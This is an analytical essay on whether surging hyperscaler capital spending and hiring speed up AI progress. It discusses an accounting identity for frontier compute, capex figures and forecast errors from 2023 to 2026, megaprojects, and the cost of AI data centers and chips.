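# Does Surging Investment and Hiring Speed Up AI Progress?

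## The claim that money and people speed up AI, and the terms needed to assess it

Transformative AI is AI that would change the economy and society about as deeply as the industrial revolution did. One of the most common arguments in forecasts of when it might arrive is that heavy investment and hiring must bring it sooner. Technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI data centers, which Eisenhammer (2026), in *AI’s race to transform the world before the money runs out*, found to be more than was once invested in railways or the internet. The same companies are bidding against each other for researchers.

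Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI employee, made an early and widely read version of this argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he self-published in June 2024. The first essay, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, splits AI progress into growth in computing power, more efficient algorithms, and "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as working through a problem step by step. He attributed the growth in computing power, roughly threefold per year, mainly to "mammoth investment" and only secondarily to better chips. He expected better algorithms to become harder to find, but thought the labs' rapidly growing investment of money and talent would keep producing them. Extending these trends, he called artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant AI able to do the work of an AI researcher, "strikingly plausible" by 2027.

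### From dollars to capability

The argument is a chain, and money can leak out at each link.

Money first buys chips and the servers, buildings and power equipment needed to use them. Most of this spending is capital expenditure, or capex, which means spending on long-lived assets rather than running costs like salaries. The largest spenders are the hyperscalers, companies that run data centers at the largest scale, mainly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta.

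The chips must then be installed in a building with power and cooling before they can provide compute. Compute means the computing power available to train or run AI models, or the number of operations used to do so. Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. A chip with twice the H100's peak speed counts as two, though it may not be exactly twice as fast on a given job. The research group Epoch AI, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), estimated that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of these were running, assuming installation takes three months.

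Only part of that compute goes to frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general models. The rest goes to uses such as ranking posts and advertisements, serving cloud customers and generating images. Epoch AI guesses that the five best-resourced labs together used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025.

Each lab then divides its compute between serving customers and research. Training adjusts a model's internal settings on data until the model performs well. Inference is running the trained model, whether for customers or within research. Serving customers brings in revenue but does not by itself improve the next model. Labs improve the next model with research compute, which covers experiments, data generation and training runs, including the final run that produces the released model. Outsiders can rarely see how a lab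 divides its chips between these uses. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed that this information be made public and gave a snapshot of its own allocation.

At the end of the chain, how much capability a lab gets from its compute depends on its methods. Algorithmic progress is improvement in these methods that lets a model reach the same capability with less compute. Epoch AI estimated that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. So a lab could keep producing better models for a while without adding chips.

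Besides chips, money buys researchers, through salaries, and data, through contracts with people who write expert problems and build practice tasks for models. These inputs depend on each other, since researchers need compute to test their ideas. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of all AI progress to algorithmic progress, which it says comes from labor and experiments, and the rest to larger training runs and more spending on data. If that split is roughly right, money spent on chips contributes to progress through the experiments it funds as well as through a bigger final training run.

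### An accounting identity

The links between spending and frontier compute obey simple arithmetic. The compute that frontier labs gain in a year equals the dollars spent on AI hardware, times the compute each dollar buys, times the labs' share of the result. Dividing one year's figures by the previous year's gives an identity in growth factors:

growth in frontier compute = growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar × growth in the frontier's share

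Here is the identity at work on invented round numbers.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $100 billion | $150 billion | 1.5 |
| H100-equivalents per $1 billion | 20,000 | 24,000 | 1.2 |
| Frontier labs' share | 20% | 25% | 1.25 |
| H100-equivalents gained by frontier labs | 400,000 | 900,000 | 2.25 |

Spending rose by 50%, but frontier compute more than doubled because chips became better value and the labs took a larger share. That share cannot grow forever. If it stays at 25% in year 3, spending will have to rise by almost 88%, rather than 50%, for frontier compute to grow by another factor of 2.25.

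The terms have to cover the same purchases, which is difficult with real data. Epoch AI estimated that hyperscaler capex grew about 70% a year and that chips' cost-effectiveness improved about 30% a year. Together, those rates imply that newly installed compute would multiply by about 2.2 each year, but Epoch AI estimated that the compute installed worldwide in 2025 was 2.7 times the previous year's. These estimates are compatible because hyperscalers are not the only buyers of AI chips, and their spending on those chips can grow faster than their total capex.

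The identity also covers only compute. How much capability that compute produces and how much researchers and data contribute are empirical questions.

### Sustaining, accelerating and signalling

People who point to AI spending often merge three claims. The first is that investment sustains the existing pace of progress, which would slow without ever more money. The second is that investment raises the pace, so that each year brings more progress than the last. The third is that investment is a sign that insiders expect transformative AI soon. Evidence for one of these claims may well not support another.

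A formula from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a supporter of heavy investment, shows the difference between sustaining AI progress and accelerating it. In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If that is literally true, a lab that devotes 1, then 10, then 100 units of resources to successive yearly models gains the same amount of intelligence each year. To speed up, it would have to multiply its resources by more than ten each year. A lab that devotes 100 units every year gains nothing further from that spending after the first year. The level of spending therefore doesn't show whether progress is accelerating. The pace depends on how fast spending grows, and spending accelerates progress only if its growth rate rises.

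Altman was still bullish. He argued that the economic value of intelligence rises so steeply that he saw no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop soon. This is mostly the sustaining claim, since he was arguing that the money would keep coming.

In practice, AI would still progress if spending stayed flat, because chips accumulate. Suppose the invented labs in the table own the 1.3 million H100-equivalents they gained over the two years, and then add 900,000 every year. Their compute keeps rising, but its annual growth rate falls from 69% to 41% to 29%.

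Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned this reasoning into a model that includes algorithmic progress. They measured capability by time horizon, a metric from the AI evaluation group METR: the length of task, in the time it takes a skilled person, that an AI agent completes half the time. The model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

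Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, E is compute for experiments, and A is a multiplier for the quality of the algorithms. In the first equation, the time horizon depends on training compute adjusted for algorithm quality. The second equation describes research, and dividing it by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. When β is above zero, each improvement makes the next proportional gain harder, so experimental compute has to keep growing to hold the growth rate of A steady. Over time, that rate settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, and F is a power law (so a given percentage rise in its input always yields the same percentage rise in output), the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute. Halving the growth rate of compute would then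 halve the growth rate of the time horizon, even though total compute would still be rising.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute grows every year but more slowly after about 2028. Month-long tasks then arrived in 2033 instead of 2029. The dates deserve little weight because they extend a trend that has since changed, but the result still suggests that slower compute growth delays progress. It also assumes that only compute, never labor, limits research, which many would contest. This assumption rules out a future in which AI systems do the research and set off a feedback loop. An appendix adds human researchers as an input with their own growth term. The original result still holds when researchers and compute grow at similar rates.

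AI progress has sped up. Epoch AI found that the top score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, grew almost twice as fast in the two years from April 2024 as in the two years before. A broader check, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four metrics. But the timing fits a new method better than a surge of money. The acceleration coincided with reasoning models. Developers train these models, largely through practice on graded tasks, to work through a problem before answering. Hyperscaler capex meanwhile grew at a fairly steady 70% a year, which by the logic above predicts a steady pace of progress. Investment surely helped pay for the new method, but rising capex doesn't show that investment caused the acceleration.

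AI itself is another possible cause of faster AI progress. In November 2026, AP (2026) reported an independent finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The finding came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how much AI tools were speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot easily separate the effect of the tools from that of extra chips and staff. The tools' effect also depends on investment, because AI systems that do research run on purchased compute.

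A sudden jump in capability at one lab may be a one-time gain rather than a lasting acceleration. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered the possibility that Anthropic had raised training compute by an unusually large amount for one generation of models. Such an increase makes capabilities arrive earlier, but the lab cannot repeat it every generation, so progress then continues at its old rate.

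The signalling claim is different because it concerns belief. Aschenbrenner wrote that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs, understood what was coming, and he described boardroom plans that gained another zero every six months. On this view, the spending reveals what well-informed people think. That may be true, but a chip computes just as fast whatever its buyer expects from AI. The chips will still advance capability if the buyers are wrong about what is coming, and the buyers could be right for reasons that have little to do with their spending.

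How much the signal tells us depends on whether companies would spend as much without expecting transformative AI, and quite possibly they would. Aschenbrenner's *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* explains investment by expected returns. In its example, a third of Microsoft Office's roughly 350 million paying subscribers might buy an AI add-on at $100 a month, which would bring in about $140 billion a year without AI transforming society. Treating investment as further evidence also risks double counting. Aschenbrenner said that he drew on public information, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip, so an outsider who already believes the public trendlines should not become much more confident because investors believe them too. Insiders also have a financial stake. Fortune (2025) profiled Aschenbrenner as the head of a $1.5 billion hedge fund, though this at least shows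 that he believes what he says.

### The doubters, and what they concede

There has long been some doubt that money is the main driver of AI progress. An earlier analysis by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, projected that a trillion-dollar version of one model would reach a pass rate of only about 90% on a test. It also noted that users had already beaten that figure by using existing models more inventively.

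More recent doubters mostly accept that investment drives progress but question how long investment can keep growing. Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that the leading labs have been expanding partly by taking a larger share of the world's compute. Once they can no longer do so, keeping up fourfold yearly growth would require total capex to more than double every year, which Epoch AI considered feasible only if AI began to accelerate economic growth dramatically. Epoch AI has also estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between starting a project and deploying the result. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* argues that without a transformative commercial success, funding cannot sustain the present pace beyond about 2029.

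Other reports take intermediate positions. In *What will AI look like in 2030?*, Epoch AI saw little sign that developers would stop investing, and no particular reason to expect algorithmic progress to accelerate. In effect, it accepted the sustaining claim and withheld judgment on the accelerating one. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) described developers as betting that computing power will remain important, and considered it plausible that progress to 2030 could slow, continue or accelerate dramatically.

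The two sides are closer than they first appear. In an addendum to his forecast, Aschenbrenner called the current scale-up a set of one-time gains. Spending can rise from a million dollars per model to hundreds of billions only once, and after that most of the scientific talent will already be working on AI. If the scale-up does not produce AGI, he expected a "slow slog" from the early 2030s. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* similarly argues that progress needs exponential growth in both investment and the research workforce, and that both meet bottlenecks around 2030, so either AGI arrives by about then or progress slows significantly. The two sides still disagree about whether, before this burst of money and hiring runs out, it will advance AI enough to pay for the next round or do the research itself.

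## How much is being spent, 2023 to 2026, and what forecasters expected

The largest technology companies are expected to spend about five times as much on data centers and equipment in 2026 as they did in 2023. The investment company Vanguard puts this spending, known as hyperscaler capex, at $154 billion in 2023, $241 billion in 2024, $416 billion in 2025 and an estimated $777 billion in 2026. Its chart does not name the companies, and analysts differ in which ones they count. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally on the blog Platformonomics, counts Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. The market research firm TrendForce counts nine companies, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*: those four, Oracle, and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu.

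| Capex in $ billions | Vanguard (companies not named) | Growth in Vanguard's series | Fitzgerald (four companies) | TrendForce (nine companies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 154 | −3% | | |
| 2024 | 241 | 56% | about 250 | |
| 2025 | 416 | 73% | | about 465 |
| 2026 | 777 (estimate) | 87% | 720–740 (company guidance) | 957 (forecast) |
| 2027 | about 1,100 (consensus) | about 42% | about 1,000 ("seems likely") | over 1,500 (forecast) |

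Two of these entries are calculated from other figures. Fitzgerald notes that the four companies' spending in the third quarter of 2026 equaled 84% of their spending in all of 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $250 billion. TrendForce expects its nine companies' capex to rise 106% in 2026, which implies about $465 billion in 2025.

If compute drives progress, the growth rate of spending matters more than its level. In Vanguard's series, that rate has risen for three years, from 56% to 87%. It has averaged 72% a year since 2023, close to Epoch AI's estimate of about 70%. Part of the 2024 jump was a rebound from a slightly weaker 2023, but the later increases were not. So, at least in dollar terms, investment has met the condition for AI progress to speed up rather than just continue.

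The nine companies TrendForce tracks are on course to more than double their capex in 2026, without the economic boom that Epoch AI thought necessary to sustain such growth. But none of the forecasts in the table shows their capex more than doubling again in 2027.

### The third quarter of 2026

By Fitzgerald's count, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent just over $210 billion between July and September 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. The 2025 figures below come from the 2025 edition of the same tally, Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX*. Guidance is what a company tells investors it expects to spend.

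| $ billions | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Growth | Guidance for 2026, given in January | Guidance for 2026, given in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 36.1 | 78.7 | 118% | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 24.0 | 51.4 | 114% | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 34.9 | 45.2 | 30% | over 140 (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 19.4 | 34.9 | 80% | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | 114.3 | 210.2 | 84% | over 640 | 720–740 |

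These numbers match the companies' own reports. Alphabet's results show capex of $51.36 billion, the third quarter in a row in which it at least doubled from a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Meta's financial report shows $34.91 billion (Xinhua, 2026, *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct*). Microsoft's finance chief gave investors the $45.2 billion figure and the $170 billion plan for the calendar year, according to Chittum (2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

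The highlights of Amazon's results give cash flows for the past twelve months rather than quarterly capex. Amazon (2026) reported $168.3 billion of cash from operations in the year to September and a net outflow of $42.4 billion after subtracting purchases of property and equipment. It therefore spent $210.7 billion on those purchases, up from $115.9 billion a year earlier.

Amazon's guidance of $220 billion for 2026 is hard to reconcile with those accounts. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, put the company's 2025 capex at $128 billion. Amazon had spent about $90 billion of that by the end of September 2025, which leaves about $38 billion for the final quarter. Subtracting this from the $210.7 billion spent in the twelve months to September 2026 gives roughly $173 billion for the first nine months of 2026. To meet its guidance, Amazon would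 have to cut its cash spending from about $76 billion in the third quarter to about $47 billion in the fourth. The third quarter may have included some unusually large payments. If it didn't, the guidance is too low, and so is the $720–740 billion total.

The companies have not given investors figures for their 2027 spending, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald infers from these and similar comments that the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars between them. TrendForce recently raised its 2027 growth forecast for the nine companies from 50% to 60%, which would take their spending past $1.5 trillion. At that rate, their annual spending would grow by a smaller percentage than in 2026 but by more dollars, about $575 billion compared with about $490 billion.

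### Why the totals differ

Some of the difference between these series comes from which companies they include. TrendForce's 2026 total is over $200 billion higher than the four companies' guidance because it includes five more companies, four of them Chinese. TrendForce's total still leaves out a lot of AI investment, such as the chips that smaller specialist cloud companies buy.

Capex figures also differ because some include the full value of finance leases and others include only cash paid. A finance lease is a rental on terms so close to ownership that accountants treat it as a purchase. Amazon's third-quarter capex was $78.7 billion in Fitzgerald's tally, which includes finance leases, but $75.9 billion by the company's own cash measure, according to 陆 (2026), *盘后股价下跌超7%，亚马逊高额资本支出“吓坏”华尔街*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

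The gap between the two measures' growth rates is much wider at Microsoft. Its total capex rose 30% over the year, from $34.9 billion to $45.2 billion. Its cash capex rose 103%, from $19.4 billion to $39.4 billion (the latter figure is from 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩*, 2026). A year earlier Microsoft had signed $11.1 billion of finance leases in one quarter, mostly for large data center sites, so its total included a lot of capex that it had not paid for. Comparing one year's total with the next year's cash would therefore give a misleading growth rate. Using the cash figures for Amazon and Microsoft lowers the four companies' quarterly total only from $210 billion to about $202 billion, so the choice of measure affects growth rates much more than the combined level.

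It probably also explains why, in the yearly table, Fitzgerald's four companies outspent Vanguard's unnamed group in 2024 but are set to spend less than it in 2026. The figures would follow this pattern if Vanguard counted only cash but included a fifth, fast-growing company, and Oracle is the obvious candidate.

Not all of the money goes to AI. Amazon's capex includes warehouses, robots and satellites. Fitzgerald estimates that its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for about 73% of the third-quarter total, or about $57 billion, though he also gives a figure of $51.1 billion, which doesn't fit his own percentages. Cloud customers also use many of those servers for ordinary websites and databases. The other three companies spend overwhelmingly on data centers, but a large part of that pays for buildings rather than chips. Alphabet put about 65% of its third-quarter infrastructure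 spending into servers and networking equipment and 35% into the data centers themselves. At Microsoft, about three-quarters of the quarter's capex went to short-lived assets such as memory chips, up from roughly half in the same quarter a year earlier. Since a building can last decades and a server perhaps six years, a shift toward equipment should mean more compute per dollar of capex in the short run, if equipment prices don't change.

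Rented capacity causes the opposite problem, because some AI spending doesn't appear in a company's capex. S&P Global (2026) noted that Alphabet was supplementing its own data centers with more expensive capacity from other cloud companies because it could not build fast enough. Ordinary cloud rental is a running cost for Alphabet and capex for whoever owns the servers. Meta also rents, and Amazon's results list it among the customers that signed new AWS agreements. Adding Meta's cloud bills to Amazon's capex would count the same machines twice, but ignoring rentals understates Meta's access to compute. The cleanest way to calculate the world total is to count equipment once, when its owner buys it, but capex is a poor guide to how much compute any one developer can use.

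### What the forecasters expected

Wall Street analysts underestimated the growth in hyperscaler capex in both 2024 and 2025. At the start of each year, the consensus forecast, which averages the estimates of the analysts who follow each company, implied growth of about 20%, but capex grew by more than 50% both times, according to Goldman Sachs's *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026*, published in December 2025. The consensus for 2026 was then $527 billion, up from $465 billion before the companies reported their third-quarter results that autumn.

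Aschenbrenner made a much bolder forecast in June 2024. He projected that annual AI investment worldwide would grow from about $150 billion in 2024 to about $500 billion around 2026, $2 trillion around 2028 and $8 trillion around 2030. He called this a rough calculation and based it on extending trends rather than on company plans.

In the comparison below, the error is the forecast minus the outcome, as a percentage of the outcome, so a negative error means the forecast was too low. The dollar figures for 2024 and 2025 are Vanguard's total for the previous year plus 20% growth, assuming that Goldman Sachs and Vanguard count much the same companies. Full-year 2026 outcomes are the latest estimates or the midpoint of guidance.

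| Forecast | When made | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus, hyperscaler capex in 2024 | Start of 2024 | $185 billion | $241 billion | −23% |
| Consensus, hyperscaler capex in 2025 | Start of 2025 | $289 billion | $416 billion | −30% |
| Consensus, hyperscaler capex in 2026 | December 2025 | $527 billion | $777 billion | −32% |
| Aschenbrenner, world AI investment in 2026 | June 2024 | $500 billion | $730 billion (four companies, all capex) | −32%, on a loose match |
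| Guidance from the four companies for 2026 | January 2026 | $640 billion | $730 billion | −12% |
| Consensus, Alphabet's capex in 2026 | July 2026 | $188 billion | $200 billion | −6% |
| Microsoft, its own capex in Q3 2026 | Before the quarter's results | Over $50 billion | $45.2 billion | At least +11% |
| Analysts, Microsoft's cash capex in Q3 2026 | Before the quarter's results | $45.9 billion | $39.4 billion | +17% |

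Every forecast of a full year's spending was too low, and Wall Street analysts' start-of-year forecasts missed by slightly more each time. Analysts apparently learned little from their first two errors. One likely reason is that they rely on what the companies tell them. Just before Alphabet's July 2026 results, the consensus for its 2026 capex was $187.8 billion, within the company's guidance of $180–190 billion. Alphabet then raised its guidance to $195–205 billion, above the consensus.

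The companies themselves have mostly forecast too little spending and then raised their forecasts. Alphabet forecast $85 billion for 2025, raised that to $91–93 billion in October and spent about $91 billion. Microsoft told investors in mid-2025 that its capex would grow more slowly in the fiscal year to June 2026 than in the year before, then reversed that guidance one quarter later. But Microsoft's entry in the January 2026 guidance probably exaggerates the later revision. Fitzgerald's estimate of over $140 billion matches one he made in October 2025 for that fiscal year, whereas the $170 billion covers calendar year 2026, so some of the difference arises because spending was rising and the calendar year ends six months later.

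The two forecasts that came out too high both concern Microsoft's latest quarter. *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the company had forecast spending of more than $50 billion. Microsoft blamed the shortfall on late deliveries of capacity from outside suppliers, and its finance chief told analysts that demand still exceeded supply. Forecasters have underestimated how much companies want to spend over a year or more, but they can overestimate how much companies manage to spend in a single quarter.

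Consensus forecasts were too low for three years, but those years were all part of the same boom, so they are weaker evidence of a permanent bias than they seem. Forecasts can also be too high when sentiment changes. Hyperscaler capex grew 21% in 2022, and anyone who had projected the same growth for 2023 would have been about 25% too high. Adding a standard upward correction to today's consensus would therefore be rash.

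Aschenbrenner's forecast, the most bullish well-known one of 2024, is harder to score because it covered AI investment worldwide, while the $730 billion is all capex, AI or not, by four companies. His $500 billion is 68% of that. If more than 68% of the four companies' capex goes to AI, which seems likely given what they buy, his forecast was too low even before counting anyone else's spending. He expected investment to multiply by 3.3 between 2024 and 2026, close to the 3.2 in Vanguard's series, so he probably started from too low a figure.

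Spending in 2026 should therefore change a timeline forecast only if it differs from what the forecast assumed. Someone who relied on Wall Street's estimates should now expect more compute sooner. Aschenbrenner's trend has roughly held, so anyone who adopted it has little reason to update, at least on spending.

The skeptics mostly avoided forecasting spending. The best-known skeptical report, Goldman Sachs's *Gen AI: Too Much Spend, Too Little Benefit?* of June 2024, estimated that technology companies, utilities and others would spend about $1 trillion on AI infrastructure "in coming years". This forecast can't be scored because it has no end date, but spending rose quickly. Vanguard's hyperscalers alone will have spent about $1.2 trillion in 2025 and 2026, including non-AI spending. The report's skepticism was about returns. Jim Covello, Goldman's head of global equity research, doubted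 that AI would solve problems valuable enough to justify the cost. He guessed that investors' enthusiasm might begin to fade if important uses did not become more apparent within 12 to 18 months, or by the end of 2025. Capex growth sped up in 2026. This doesn't refute him, since his guess was conditional and companies can keep spending on something that will never be profitable, but it does count against using doubts about AI's profitability to predict when the spending will stop.

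Spending in 2028 will test the forecasts more sharply. The consensus in Vanguard's chart is that hyperscaler capex will reach about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and stay between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion through 2030. Aschenbrenner's figure for 2028 is $2 trillion. If the consensus is right this time, companies will still add enormous amounts of compute each year, but rising spending will no longer help make each year's addition larger than the last.

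### Megaprojects: announced, contracted, spent and switched on

The largest numbers in AI investment come from announcements of single projects, which are the least reliable guide to how much compute exists. An announced project is only an intention until contracts are signed, and those contracts often spread the obligations over many years and sometimes let a party back out. The money shows up as capex only when someone pays for buildings and equipment, and developers can't use the chips until they are running.

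Stargate shows how far announced investment can run ahead of working data centers. On January 21, 2025, OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX announced at the White House that they intended to invest $500 billion in American data centers over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. That averages $125 billion a year, less than Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta each plan to spend in 2026, using the midpoint of Meta's range. In September 2025, OpenAI said it had planned sites with nearly 7 of the intended 10 gigawatts of power capacity, and over $400 billion of investment over the following three years. The firmest part was an agreement with Oracle worth over $300 billion across five years. At that point, OpenAI had only begun early training and inference on the first racks of chips at a single site in Abilene, Texas.

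Stargate's cost so far is difficult to isolate because the partners pay for different parts. When Oracle buys servers for OpenAI, the spending counts toward Oracle's capex and therefore toward TrendForce's nine-company total. Adding Stargate's $500 billion to the hyperscalers' capex would count some money twice.

Meta's projects in Louisiana and Texas present the opposite problem. Fitzgerald puts their expected cost at $41 billion. Meta owns 20% of them and has committed to pay that share of the cost, about $8 billion, while outside investors provide the rest. In October 2025, after the Louisiana deal, Meta's finance chief said that the construction cost of that data center would no longer appear in Meta's capex, and that the company would record its own 20% contributions under other investing cash flows. So after such a deal, a large AI data center can be built for Meta's use without adding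 to its reported capex. As of late 2026, Meta has announced these projects, signed the contracts and begun to pay, but its leases on the finished buildings don't begin until 2028 in Texas and 2029 in Louisiana.

Other projects have moved faster. Amazon announced in October 2025 that Project Rainier was running for Anthropic, less than a year after first describing the plan. The cluster has nearly 500,000 of Amazon's own Trainium2 chips and spans Indiana and other states. In 2025 Microsoft described its Fairwater site in Wisconsin as the world's most powerful AI data center, due to go online in 2026 and eventually reach two gigawatts. The two-gigawatt figure refers to the site's full size, but a site counts as online when its first building opens.

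Company-wide figures suggest how much spending is still to come. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion in leases that had not yet started and other obligations. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, put the total at $1.08 trillion, extending past 2031. That is more than five times what Alphabet expects to spend on capex in all of 2026. The commitments are not all future capex, because they also cover energy and inventory, including parts for AI chip systems that Alphabet sells to others. But they make it less likely that Alphabet's spending will stop abruptly, and they show that contracted sums can be far larger than what a company has paid.

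Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2026 that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds. At that rate, it would install about 2.25 million chips in a year. Jassy also said that customers were taking up new capacity almost as fast as Amazon installed it, so little of this hardware appears to sit idle once it works.

Late deliveries held Microsoft's third-quarter capex below forecast and led the company to cut its plan for calendar 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion. Microsoft still wanted the capacity and expected the delayed deliveries in the second half of its fiscal year, from January to June 2027. The money will still buy compute, but later than Microsoft and its investors had expected.

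## How much computing power a dollar buys

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimated in May 2026 that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs about $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. A data center of this size can draw roughly as much electricity as a million American homes. Servers, the machines that hold the AI chips, make up 60% of the total cost of ownership. That total includes the running costs, each up-front cost spread over the years the equipment lasts, and a charge for the money tied up in the equipment.

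The estimate is for a typical site that an American hyperscaler owns and fills with Nvidia's GB200 chips. Epoch AI puts the total cost at $8.5 billion a year. Each dollar spent on servers and networking adds 24 cents to the annual cost, while each dollar spent on buildings adds 13 cents because buildings last longer. We can use these figures to estimate roughly how the $38 billion is divided.

| | Up-front cost | Cost per year | Share of yearly cost |
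|---|---|---|---|
| Servers, including chips | $21 billion | $5.1 billion | 60% |
| Networking | $3 billion | $0.7 billion | 8% |
| Buildings, power equipment and cooling | $14 billion | $1.8 billion | 21% |
| Running costs | | $0.9 billion | 11% |
| Total | $38 billion | $8.5 billion | 100% |

The split between networking and buildings is the least certain part, since rounding in the published figures could shift a couple of billion dollars from one to the other. But the brokerage Bernstein found similar proportions. According to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, Bernstein put mechanical and electrical systems at close to a third of the total, including about 6% for generators and turbines, 5% for transformers and 4% for backup power supplies. It put network switches at about 3%, and network cards and copper cabling at a few percent more.

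Electricity costs about $0.6 billion a year, or 7% of the total, at the price and usage that Epoch AI assumed. The lifespan of the computing equipment matters far more. The total yearly cost would rise from $8.5 billion to about $13 billion if the equipment lasted only three years, and fall to about $7 billion if it lasted seven.

Published costs per gigawatt also depend on which power is counted. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives $44 billion per gigawatt of server power but about $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, which includes cooling and other overheads.

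### Price-performance

Price-performance is the computing power per dollar of hardware. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) measures it as the operations a chip can perform each second divided by its launch price. New chips usually cost more than old ones, but their performance rises by more than their price. After inflation, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, and Epoch AI estimates that it delivers about 200 times the performance. A dollar therefore buys about 37 times as much computing power.

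The usual rule of thumb for the yearly improvement comes from Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*. Epoch AI's newer estimate is 49% a year since 2023, or 45% before adjusting for inflation. It weights each chip by what buyers actually spent on it:

price-performance in a quarter = total peak performance of the chips sold ÷ total dollars spent on them

By this measure, price-performance jumps when buyers move to a new generation of chips. It improved by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, while most spending went to the H100 and its close variants. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. Those two chips accounted for 79% of spending by the end of 2025. The 49% average therefore comes largely from one change of generation, and assuming that the next will bring as large a gain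 would be risky.

### From spending growth to compute growth

Hyperscaler capex is growing about 70% a year. If computing power per dollar grows 30% a year, the older figure, then new compute multiplies by about 2.2 (1.7 × 1.3) each year. In October 2026, Epoch AI measured faster growth than this, with the computing power of chips sold each quarter multiplying by about 2.5 each year since 2024, or doubling every nine months.

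The newer price-performance figure closes most of the gap. Capex figures are not adjusted for inflation, so the right rate to use is the unadjusted 45%, and 1.7 × 1.45 is about 2.5. The data are too uncertain to justify such a close match. Price-performance could plausibly have improved by anything from 36% to 66% a year after inflation, and capex also covers buildings and ordinary servers. Epoch AI also has to infer most chip sales from financial reports and analysts' estimates, and most of the ranges in its *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two.

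Spending on chips is a better guide than total capex. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, a rise of 63%. Buyers in 2025 also got 91% more performance per dollar than buyers in 2024. Together these figures imply that buyers bought 3.1 times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024, somewhat more than the 2.7-fold rise in newly installed compute. Some chips sold late in the year were not yet running, and the two estimates measure performance differently.

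*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of the largest AI computing clusters, also found that performance doubled every nine months, while hardware cost grew by a factor of 1.9 each year. That implies price-performance improved by about 30% a year, in line with the older rule of thumb. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but it suggests that the same growth in compute can come from different mixes of higher spending and better chips.

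New capacity grew much faster in 2023, at a rate of roughly sixfold a year, and almost all of that growth came from higher spending. Quarterly spending on AI chips quadrupled from $3.8 billion in the first quarter to $15.5 billion in the last, while price-performance barely changed. Spending could grow that fast because the market was still small. Quadrupling again from the $60 billion a quarter of late 2025 would bring spending on chips alone to nearly $1 trillion a year, about as much as TrendForce expects the nine companies in its forecast to spend on everything in 2026.

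Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI's evidence for this is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, whose sales did not yet appear in the company's accounts for the quarter ending in July 2026.

If the computing power a dollar buys grows 45% a year, a flat budget will buy about three times as much new compute after three years. If new compute instead grew 2.5-fold a year, the increase would be nearly 16-fold. So if hyperscaler capex levels off after 2027, as some analysts expect, growth in new compute will slow sharply unless chips improve much faster or a larger share of the money goes to them.

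### When extra money raises prices

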